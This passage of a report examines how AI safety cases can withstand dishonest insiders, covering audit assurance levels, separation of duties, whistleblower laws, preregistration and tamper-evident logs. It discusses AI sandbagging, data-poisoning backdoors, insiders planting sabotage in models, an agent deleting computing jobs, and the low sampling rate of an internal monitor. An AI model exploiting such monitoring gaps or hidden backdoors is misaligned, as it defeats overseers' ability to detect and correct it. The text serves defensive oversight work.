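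Bad faith threatens these arguments more than honest error does. Two honest mistakes usually coincide by bad luck, but a dishonest manager who knows that the case has two legs has a reason to corrupt both. Each leg should therefore have its own funders, staff and record-keepers, as well as its own method. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen were independent in this way, because the researchers had no stake in the sale of the cars.

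### Writing the assumption down

The authors can then state whose dishonesty the case should withstand. The developer in our example, which has two people on each duty and an outside re-test, might write: "This case holds if any one contributor is dishonest. If the whole evaluation team is dishonest, it relies on the outside re-tester, who reports directly to the board and would probably detect a false result. It does not hold if the team and the re-tester collude."

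Stating only the number of dishonest contributors a case can survive would be less useful. A case that survives five may be weaker than it sounds, because five people with the same manager and the same bonus may in practice behave like one. It is safer to count any group under common pressure as a single contributor when measuring the smallest cut set.

How many dishonest people a case should withstand depends on how much harm a false claim could do and how much anyone stands to gain from it. For a minor change to a system already in use, it may be enough for the case to hold up if one employee is dishonest. A case for releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon should probably hold up even if the whole company is dishonest, which requires outsiders with a good deal of access.

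### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for such outside checks. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company gives. Auditors at higher levels see more, stay longer and take less on trust. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the last column describes the situation as Brundage and colleagues saw it in January 2026.

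| Level | Access | Methods | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Typically a few weeks of queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents and written statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, a limited red-team exercise and interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records and staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, and checking that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
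| AAL-3 (high) | Years of full access to all models, training data and safety-related internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, accounting for the use of computing power, and review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous access, with logs that reveal tampering and inspections of sites at short notice | Hardware attestation, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers, and attacks on the verification tools themselves | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

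Attestation means cryptographic or hardware evidence that a particular program ran on particular inputs. The dates for AAL-2 and above were based on the assumption that somebody would pay for the necessary research and preparation.

What each level can find matters more for present purposes.

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | What the auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, and any intentional concealment | The company's statements are true |
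| AAL-2 | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting, and major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties or tampering with the monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
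| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Long-established cryptography is sound |

Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may find unintentional mistakes but are less likely to find intentional deception. They nevertheless recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because they considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. A company could meet both recommendations and still deceive its auditors. At least where the stakes were very high, even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would take any opportunity to cheat.

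The assumptions in the last column are about cut sets. At AAL-1, the company alone is a cut set. At AAL-3, as long as the monitoring works, deceiving the public requires every auditor to be dishonest or incompetent. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues called for several teams with no shared dependencies, which addresses the problem of common pressure.

The scale treats the company as a single contributor, though, so it does not replace the list of individuals. AAL-2 auditors who repeat a sample of the company's tests have a fair chance of catching one tester who forged results without the company's knowledge. They have a much poorer chance if the company is determined to mislead them, since it can steer them away from what it wants to hide.

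Practice has been uneven. The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues included none of the independent tests that even AAL-1 includes. A few weeks later their organisation, METR, published a review of a different part of Anthropic's August report, after the company had shared extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk.

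### What Anthropic has assumed about its own people

Anthropic has written down some of its assumptions about bad faith, and they changed between 2025 and 2026. Its pilot report considered harm caused mainly by a model's own actions and excluded threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". For each of its three main claims about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked whether deception by the model itself could have distorted the evidence. It argued, for example, that Opus 4 was unlikely to be faking its unreliability on long tasks, because earlier models had also been unreliable and had improved only gradually.

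That was a reasonable limit for a first attempt at a new kind of document, but it means the report's conclusion of "very low, but not completely negligible" risk doesn't cover an employee who secretly trains a model to misbehave.

In August 2026 Anthropic distinguished misalignment that emerges naturally during training from misalignment that a person or an AI system engineers on purpose, for example by slipping harmful examples into the training data. Claim 8 of its core argument is that the risk from the deliberate kind is low, so the company limited the rest of its analysis to the natural kind. It argued that it would be hard to plant a flaw that could both do great damage and get past the company's training process and monitoring. It also argued that hardly anyone would want to engineer a catastrophe, because people generally act in their own interest.

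This argument, Claim 8, fits on one page of Anthropic's 186-page report, while the claim that the models lack strong covert abilities takes up about nine.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Claim 8 was true but doubted both of the reasons for it. His main objection is that someone who plants a flaw for a limited aim could cause much worse harm than they intended. For example, an engineer might train a model to overlook weaknesses in a friend's software, and the model might learn to overlook weaknesses in general.

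Past cases support this objection. Arconic wanted to sell panels and Chubu Electric wanted to restart its reactors, and neither had to want a disaster to falsify safety evidence. An argument that nobody would choose a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that nobody would risk one to meet a deadline.

Some evidence also counts against the argument from difficulty. In its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic expected backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be especially difficult to catch. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when something triggers it. Anthropic also says that its protections against model theft are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security parts of the report.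 Theft is different from tampering, but an insider who could get round controls on copying a model might well be able to alter one.

Mowshowitz also found a problem with the ratings. Anthropic defines the total risk as a sum of separate risks, so if engineered misalignment alone is "low", the total can't be "very low". Anthropic did rate the total "low", but it cited recent security incidents as the reason and wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

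The most useful way to strengthen Claim 8 would be to rely less on motive and more on how many people it would take to plant a flaw unnoticed. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If that control works, no one person can tamper with the weights through the approved route. The company could make a similar statement about the training data and the code that processes it, and list anyone, such as an administrator, who could get around the rule alone.

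Better records would also help. Mowshowitz quotes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The company intends to have this in place by the time its models can automate much of its research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows that the company was still far from this. One automated monitor sampled only 0.2 percent of some internal AI traffic, so it would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any part of a ten-step sabotage attempt there. In another case, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

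The company could also test the claim directly. Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, to see whether its pre-release audits would find them. The sabotage was overt, so catching these models would be weak evidence that the audits would catch a flaw that a skilled insider had carefully hidden. In a harder test, a few employees would try to plant hidden flaws in copies of a model, using only the access their ordinary jobs give them. The auditors would then examine those copies mixed in with clean ones, without knowing how many of each there were.

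## Dividing the work and protecting those who report misconduct

An analyst who can edit the results file alone is a cut set of one, and the obvious remedy is to require a second person for every edit. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the reasoning for this in one of its eight principles for protecting stored data. That principle, separation of privilege, is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes, so no single deception is enough to open the lock. Another principle, least privilege, is that each user should have only the access their job requires, and the administrator in the earlier example has far more.

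Requiring two keys to unlock data does little good if the keyholders can then do whatever they like with it. A later paper dealt with what each person may do to the data.

### Clark and Wilson's rules

David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* in 1987. They observed that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about stopping their own staff from falsifying records. In their example of a purchase, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a company that doesn't exist for goods that never came.

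Their model has nine rules. People have to certify that five of them hold, and the computer enforces the other four. The right-hand column applies each rule to the test of forty puzzles.

| Clark and Wilson's rule | In the puzzle test |
|---|---|
| Checking procedures confirm that the protected data are in a valid state. | A script confirms that every attempt has a log and every log has a grade. |
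| A certifier confirms that each procedure for changing the data leaves them valid. | An engineer outside the test team reads the grading software and confirms that it works as described. |
| Only certified procedures can change the data. | Nobody can open the results file in an editor and type in a new score. |
| Each user can run only the procedures listed for them, on the data listed for them. | The tester can start a run but cannot enter a grade. |
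| A certifier confirms that the list of users separates duties. | Somebody checks that no name appears beside both running and grading. |
| The system verifies each user's identity. | Everyone has a personal login, and the team has no shared account. |
| Every procedure writes to a log that users can add to but not alter. | If a grader changes a mark, the log shows who did it, when, and what the old mark was. |
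| Procedures that accept outside input either turn it into valid data or reject it. | The software treats the model's answers as untrusted text, in case one contains instructions aimed at an AI grader. |
| Only the certifier can change the lists, and the certifier cannot run what they certify. | The engineer who approves the grading software cannot grade. |

These rules would have stopped the analyst who changed eight successes to failures, but not the tester who left out the browser and quit early, because that tester's log accurately records a poor test. Clark and Wilson relied on dividing duties to keep records consistent with what actually happened. The clerk who counts the boxes at the door has no reason to confirm a delivery that the buyer invented. An evaluation needs someone in the clerk's position, such as an engineer from another team who retries a few of the failed puzzles with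 every tool available.

The rules also work only if nobody can bypass them. Someone with full control of the computer can change the file without running any procedure, so that level of access needs two keys as well.

Clark and Wilson knew that collusion defeats separation of duties, and suggested choosing people at random for each task so that conspirators could not count on working together. Suppose a company has ten graders, two of whom have agreed to cheat, and a puzzle counts as failed only if both of its graders say so. Ten graders make 45 possible pairs, so if the company draws a new pair at random for each puzzle, the two cheats will grade about one puzzle in 45 together. They need to fail eight of the 19 puzzles that the model solved, and they have almost no chance of doing so.

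Random pairing protects much less well when graders are under the same pressure. If five of the ten graders would fail a solved puzzle to please a manager, 10 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two such graders, and the chance of eight or more false failures is about 4 percent. If eight graders would do so, there are 28 such pairs, and on average about 12 of the model's 19 successes would be marked as failures.

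### How other safety fields keep people apart

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and level 4 is for systems that must almost never fail. An assessor has to judge whether the system is as safe as its developer says, and the higher the level, the more independent of the developer the assessor must be.

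| Level | Who can assess the system |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person who did not work on it |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or preferably an independent department if the system is novel or complex |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or preferably an independent organisation if the system is novel or complex |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

The most capable AI models are both novel and complex, so by this reasoning anything comparable to SIL 3 would already call for an outside organisation. Assessors also do more than check test results. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), they examine whether the requirements themselves are complete and sufficient, then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. In the puzzle example, they would ask whether 30 percent was a sensible threshold.

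Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains the scale as protection against self-confirmation bias, and warns that many organisations notice they lack independence only late in a project, when the assessors are already part of the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in saying this, but the warning is plausible. A more serious weakness in the standard, where bad faith is concerned, is that an in-house body can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from the developers', as the manufacturer Omron notes in its guidance. Such a body may be good at finding honest errors, but it could still answer to the same chief executive as the developers.

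Clinical trials separate people by what they are allowed to know. In many large trials, only an independent data monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see how patients on each treatment are doing before the trial ends. The company paying for the trial does not see these comparisons, so it can't adjust the trial to suit them. The committee can recommend stopping early if a treatment is doing harm or has clearly worked. An AI company could likewise hide the scores from the people who choose the puzzles until the test is over. The designer in the earlier example could swap out three solvable puzzles only because they had watched a trial run.

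A committee that has seen the data can also contradict the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and the US government that the announcement might rest on outdated data, and a government institute made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca then published a figure of 76 percent. The difference was small, and the company may not have meant to mislead anyone, but the correction came quickly because the committee could report its concern to someone outside the company.

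A fraud prompted the rules for laboratory safety testing. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest American companies testing drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals. Its staff replaced dead animals with new ones and invented results for tests they had not done. A scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uncovered this in 1976 by checking the raw records of a study of an arthritis drug. Regulators later judged 618 of 867 of the laboratory's studies invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former executives.

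The FDA responded in 1978 with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which require every laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. Nobody in the unit may take part in a study that it monitors. The unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, inspects each one while it is under way, compares the final report with the raw data and signs a dated statement that goes into the report. An AI company could copy nearly all of this. The master schedule is especially useful because someone other than the testers maintains the list of tests.

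The quality assurance unit required by Good Laboratory Practice reports to the laboratory's own management. At Industrial Bio-Test, it would have been reporting misconduct to some of the people responsible for it. Good Laboratory Practice addresses this problem with government inspections, but AI evaluations mostly have no equivalent.

### Who should do what in an AI evaluation

The table shows one reasonable way to divide up the puzzle test. Each role has someone in a position to notice if its holder cheats, and the holder must not also be that person.

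| Role | Work | Who would notice cheating | Do not combine with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chooses the puzzles and the threshold | The tester, who sees which puzzles disappeared after a trial run | Tester, approver |
| Tester | Runs the model and draws out its ability | The records keeper, whose logs show the tools and the number of attempts | Designer, grader, records keeper |
| Grader | Decides which puzzles the model solved | A second grader, drawn at random | Tester, reporter |
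| Records keeper | Stores the logs and the list of all runs | The software certifier, who compares the list with the computing bills | Every other role |
| Software certifier | Approves the testing and grading software | The testers and graders who use it | Anyone who uses the software |
| Reporter | Writes up the results | The grader, who reads the final text | Grader, approver |
| Approver | Decides on release | The board or an outside reviewer | Every other role |

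The same pairs should not share a manager. If the tester and the records keeper both answer to the head of evaluations, that manager can ask the tester to stop early and the records keeper to overlook it. None of the first six should answer to whoever is responsible for the release date. The grader and records keeper also need a way to reach the approver without going through the reporter.

A small company will not have seven people to spare. If it has to merge roles, designing and reporting are probably the safest pair to combine, provided someone else keeps the list of runs and the grader reads the text. Record-keeping should be the last role to merge, since almost every other check relies on the logs.

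### How divided duties fail

Organisations with much stricter controls than these have still failed to stop insiders. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and bodyguard units as lessons for nuclear facilities.

Many of the failures began with trust in people who had already passed a check. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of Indira Gandhi's compound. She refused because it would look like discrimination. Two of them killed her that October, one a long-serving guard and personal favourite. Her reason was decent, and religion is a poor basis for choosing guards. A rule that no guard of any background could be near her without an independent colleague might have helped, though these two conspired.

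Formal vetting does not add much. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' study of 2,402 frauds, 64 percent of the victim organisations had run a background check on the culprit before hiring them, and 88 percent of those checks found nothing. The study can't include fraudsters whom a check kept out, so vetting may do more good than these figures suggest. But most people who commit fraud have no record of it beforehand.

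Colleagues also ignore warning signs, often because acting on them is a nuisance. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers to his colleagues. Removing him would have taken a long procedure, and he was about to move to another base, so his superiors gave him good reviews and let him transfer. Two offices of a counter-terrorism task force each believed that the other was watching his emails. An evaluation team makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it gives a careless grader a kind reference and lets them transfer to another project.

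Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the culprits had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure doesn't show how many honest people cause similar worry. If a company of 1,000 has one saboteur and 5 percent of the honest staff seem equally troubling, about 50 innocent people will raise the same concern as the saboteur. A warning sign is therefore a good reason to recheck someone's work, but not to accuse them.

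Rules also fail when people stop following them. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault had to walk through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, a medical laboratory next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there therefore knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday. An AI company might create a similar weakness if a team uses a shared login in the last week before a release because personal accounts are too slow.

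Bonuses can make this worse. The contractor guarding Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, received top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses for repelling mock attacks. Inspectors found in 2004 that its managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Several guards also said that defenders, who were in charge of the laser-tag gear used to score them, had disabled its sensors so that hits wouldn't register.

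A company would do better to enforce the few separations in the table strictly than to require a second signature on everything. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, and ignoring such rules makes it easier for people to ignore sensible ones.

Separation of privilege can fail even when people follow the rule. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only for two managers together, but in 2004 robbers took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million.

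### Collusion and tips

Nuclear security experts seem to underrate the chance that insiders will work together. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan describe, nobody rated a conspiracy of several insiders as a highly credible threat, although conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes at guarded sites in one database. Collusion is far more common in ordinary workplace fraud, where 49 percent of the cases in ACFE's study had two or more culprits. The median loss was $55,000 for one culprit, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, perhaps because groups can get round controls that would stop one person.

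Falsifying a safety case is probably more like falsifying accounts than stealing from a vault, because a whole department may want its safety case or accounts to look good. More than half of the accounting frauds involved several people, and 16 percent of those who committed accounting fraud had been under excessive pressure from inside the organisation, compared with 5 percent of all fraudsters.

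When the people who are supposed to check one another collude, someone else has to report them. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, while internal audit, the next most common means of detection, exposed 15 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

The figures come from fraud examiners describing the largest case they had recently investigated, and 90 percent of these cases involved theft or misuse of an employer's assets. Employees may be more willing to report a thief than a false safety claim that the company profits from. The figures also exclude frauds that nobody detected. A quarter is therefore probably too high for safety cases, though it is hard to say by how much.

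Who receives a report matters. Among whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel, 32 percent went first to their direct supervisor, who may be the source of the pressure. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel found frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Companies with hotlines tend to have other controls too, so the hotline may not account for the whole difference. At Hamaoka, though, objections had no effect until somebody took them to the regulator.

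### Legal protection for AI staff

An employee who reports a false safety claim risks losing their job and, at an AI company, often a large shareholding. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. Since then, California and the European Union have introduced protections that cover AI staff, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law.

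| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Whistleblower protection since August 2026 | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, and contractors |
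| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | A breach of the Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let foreigners obtain the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | The company's own channel, a public authority or, in some circumstances, the public | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |

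SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A tester who knows that a published risk report leaves out the worst score can therefore report a breach of the law without having to show that the model could cause a catastrophe. It is less clear that this would work for a safety case that only the company's board had seen.

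The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and pass reports to their directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director it accuses.

SB 53's main gap is in whom it protects. The tester and grader in the table above would almost certainly qualify. The records keeper who sees a run disappear might not, if their job is to maintain computers. A contractor hired to attack the model would not, because the law covers only employees. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities, so the records keeper would still be protected if they reported a false statement. It would be harder for them to get protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 also gives no protection for telling a journalist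 or an outside evaluator such as METR.

European protection covers many more people, and it also covers public disclosure in some cases, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it applies only to breaches of the AI Act, so someone worried about a lawful but reckless release has little protection. It is also unclear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the testing takes place.

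The federal bill would close several of these gaps. It would cover contractors, protect reports even when no law was broken, and prevent companies from using contracts to waive workers' rights under the bill. If a company punished a worker for reporting, the worker could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

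All three mostly compensate people after a company has punished them. Someone who expects years of litigation, or whose visa depends on the job, may reasonably decide to say nothing.

### Signed dissents

A company can make objecting easier by asking for objections before it decides. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them and recommended launching. The company's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The accident killed seven people, and the presidential commission that investigated it found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' opposition.

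Attaching signed dissents to a safety case would prevent that failure. Everyone in the role table would sign a statement saying either that they know of no missing test or unanswered objection, or that they do, with their reasons. The records keeper would send every statement directly to the approver, and the reporter could answer a dissent but not edit or remove it. Similarly, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who disagree with a document can file a written non-concurrence, which goes with the document to the official who signs it.

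Before this change, the colleague who remembered the trial run could keep quiet without saying anything untrue. Now, keeping quiet means signing a false statement. Suppose ten people know about the trial run, and each has a 2 percent chance of raising it unprompted but a 10 percent chance if the alternative is signing a false statement. The chance that at least one speaks up rises from 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) to 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if people decide independently, without shared pressure.

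Signatures can also become a formality. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, and a form that everyone signs on the last afternoon would give about as little assurance. It helps to ask each person only about the part they worked on, and to give them the final text several days before they sign.

A signed dissent identifies the dissenter, so the company could let people send objections to the records keeper or an outside lawyer, who would confirm that each came from a contributor and pass it on without the name. In a team of three, though, everyone can guess who wrote it. An approver who receives a case with no dissents should therefore ask when somebody last filed one and what happened to that person afterwards.

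## Fixing the tests in advance and keeping records that cannot be quietly changed

In the puzzle example, the designer, the tester, the grader and the analyst each made a choice that an honest colleague could have defended. The choices were dangerous because each person already knew, or could guess, which option would lower the score. A company can prevent much of this by deciding how the test will work before anyone runs it, and by keeping records that would reveal a later change.

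### Choices made after seeing the results

Choosing which results to report after seeing them can mislead even when every test is fair. Suppose the model can solve 35 percent of puzzles of this kind, so it should fail the developer's 30 percent limit. It will still look safe about 21 percent of the time, because by luck it will solve 11 or fewer of a random set of forty. If the team runs three such sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a false pass rises to about 50 percent, and with five sets it rises to 68 percent.

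Psychologists ran into the same problem, and many of them now preregister their studies, which means filing a dated plan in an archive before collecting data. In a Registered Report, the journal also reviews the plan and, if the plan is good enough, promises to publish the study whatever the result. The author then has less reason and less opportunity to slant the analysis.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers, but in only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

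That gap doesn't measure dishonesty. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. Even so, only about half of the Registered Reports on original studies had positive results. Researchers may also save the format for their riskier ideas. Journals have long preferred positive results, so many honest negative results were never published.

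Still, the 96 percent figure is by itself hard to believe. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, which is higher than is usual in psychology, only 80 percent of papers would report support. Unpublished failures, flexible analysis or hypotheses written after the results must account for the difference, and nobody can tell from the published papers how much each contributed.

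A plan also achieves little if nobody compares it with the final report. In the COMPare project, published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had said in advance they would measure. They found discrepancies that warranted a correction letter in 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

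### What an AI test plan should fix

The table shows what the developer in the example might write down before testing.

| Item | In the puzzle test | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fingerprint of the weights, the settings, and which later changes require a new test | Testing a weaker model than the one the company releases |
| Tasks | The forty puzzles, or a rule for drawing them at random from a larger pool | Swapping out puzzles the model can solve |
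| Elicitation | At least ten attempts per puzzle, a browser, and a minimum number of days spent improving the prompts and tools | Stopping once the score is low enough |
| Grading rule | What counts as a solution, and who decides about one that nobody foresaw | Disallowing inconvenient successes |
| Threshold | 30 percent, with the reason for it | Moving the limit after a bad result |
| Stopping rule | One run of all forty puzzles, which counts unless an outsider agrees to discard it | Repeating the test until luck provides a pass |
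| Departures | The score with and without each change, and the reason for the change | Dropping successes from the total unnoticed |

For elicitation, the plan should set only a minimum. A tester who finds a better way to prompt the model halfway through testing should use it, because the danger is a score that is too low. It seems reasonable to let testers make any change that raises the score, but to require the approver's consent for any that lowers it. If the rule in the last row had applied, the board in the example would have learned that the model solved 32.5 percent of the puzzles under the original plan and 28.9 percent after the analyst's exclusions.

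A dishonest company could still write a test plan that is easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria, not just validate the ones a company has picked. If auditors can't do that, the company could copy the Registered Report by having an outside reviewer read the plan before any testing and agree with the board that a score of 30 percent or more will stop the release. People find it easier to admit that a set of puzzles is a poor stand-in for real networks before anyone knows how the model did on them.

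### Hash commitments, logs and signatures

The developer may not want to publish the plan, because puzzles that leak onto the internet can end up in a model's training data. It can publish a hash commitment instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. The developer posts the string before testing and later gives the file to the reviewer, who runs the same function on it and compares the result with the posted string.

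If a file's contents are easy to guess, an outsider can find them by hashing every possibility. A file containing only a whole-number threshold between 1 and 100 would take at most a hundred tries, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A more serious problem is that a developer could commit to twenty different plans and later reveal only the one that suits it. Commitments are therefore of little use unless they are recorded in a numbered list that outsiders can see.

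An append-only log extends the idea to records that keep growing. In the simplest version, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash and replace the chain, so the records keeper should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. Web browsers already depend on similar public logs to help catch wrongly issued website certificates. Those logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about twenty hashes.

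A tamper-proof log protects only the entries that someone makes, so it would not have filled the gaps in Hamaoka's records. It's much better for the computer that runs the model to log each run automatically at the start, before anyone knows the score. The record then keeps abandoned runs and any trial runs from before the team wrote its plan.

Someone could also change the results between the model's raw output and the safety case, since the grader, the analyst and the reporter each handle them. Whoever is responsible for each step can sign a short statement giving the hashes of the input files, the output files and the software used. Software developers have a framework for this called in-toto, in which the project's owner also signs a list of the steps and who may perform them. If an analyst changed eight successes to failures, the hash of the edited file would no longer match the one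 the grader signed.

These measures all depend on who holds the signing keys. An administrator who can sign as anybody could defeat them alone, and so is again a cut set of one.

### Reproducible builds and the XZ Utils backdoor

A signature also shows only who released a file, and the signer may be the one acting in bad faith. This matters for the software that runs and grades the tests. Programmers write readable source code, and a build process turns it into the file that a computer runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build the grading software separately and compare hashes, so that none of them can secretly add something during the build.

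The backdoor in XZ Utils, free compression tools found on most Linux systems, shows how far a patient insider can get. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer. In 2022 several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan was helpful for more than two years and became a co-maintainer who signed releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan signed a release containing a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

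Most of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing the software. The instructions that unpacked and activated it were only in the packaged release that Linux distributors downloaded. Such packages normally contain automatically generated files that the public source lacks, so a difference between the two did not look suspicious.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases.

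Signatures did not protect against the XZ backdoor, since Jia Tan was entitled to sign. Reproducible builds would not have been enough, because anyone who rebuilt the program from the poisoned package would have got the same poisoned program. Somebody needed to recreate the package from the public source and investigate every difference. In a safety case, the equivalent is to regenerate the published score from the raw transcripts, using the public or certified version of the grading software. Somebody also needs to open the transcripts occasionally, because part of the backdoor was in public files that nobody had a reason to read.

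A score calculated from stored transcripts should come out the same every time, but new transcripts usually won't match the old ones, even with the same model and prompts. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard arithmetic on most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the result can also change with the software and with how many requests a server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, the word fragment that a model produces at each step, and every later token may then change too. Engineers can make a model's output repeatable, though this reduced speed by about 20 percent in one implementation. Otherwise, a dishonest tester can use this variation as an excuse when someone else runs the same test and gets a different result.

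### Proving that a test ran as described

The records described so far all rely on someone's word that the transcripts came from the stated model. Attestation can replace that word with a signature from a chip. Some processors can seal off part of a computer, called an enclave, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The chip measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

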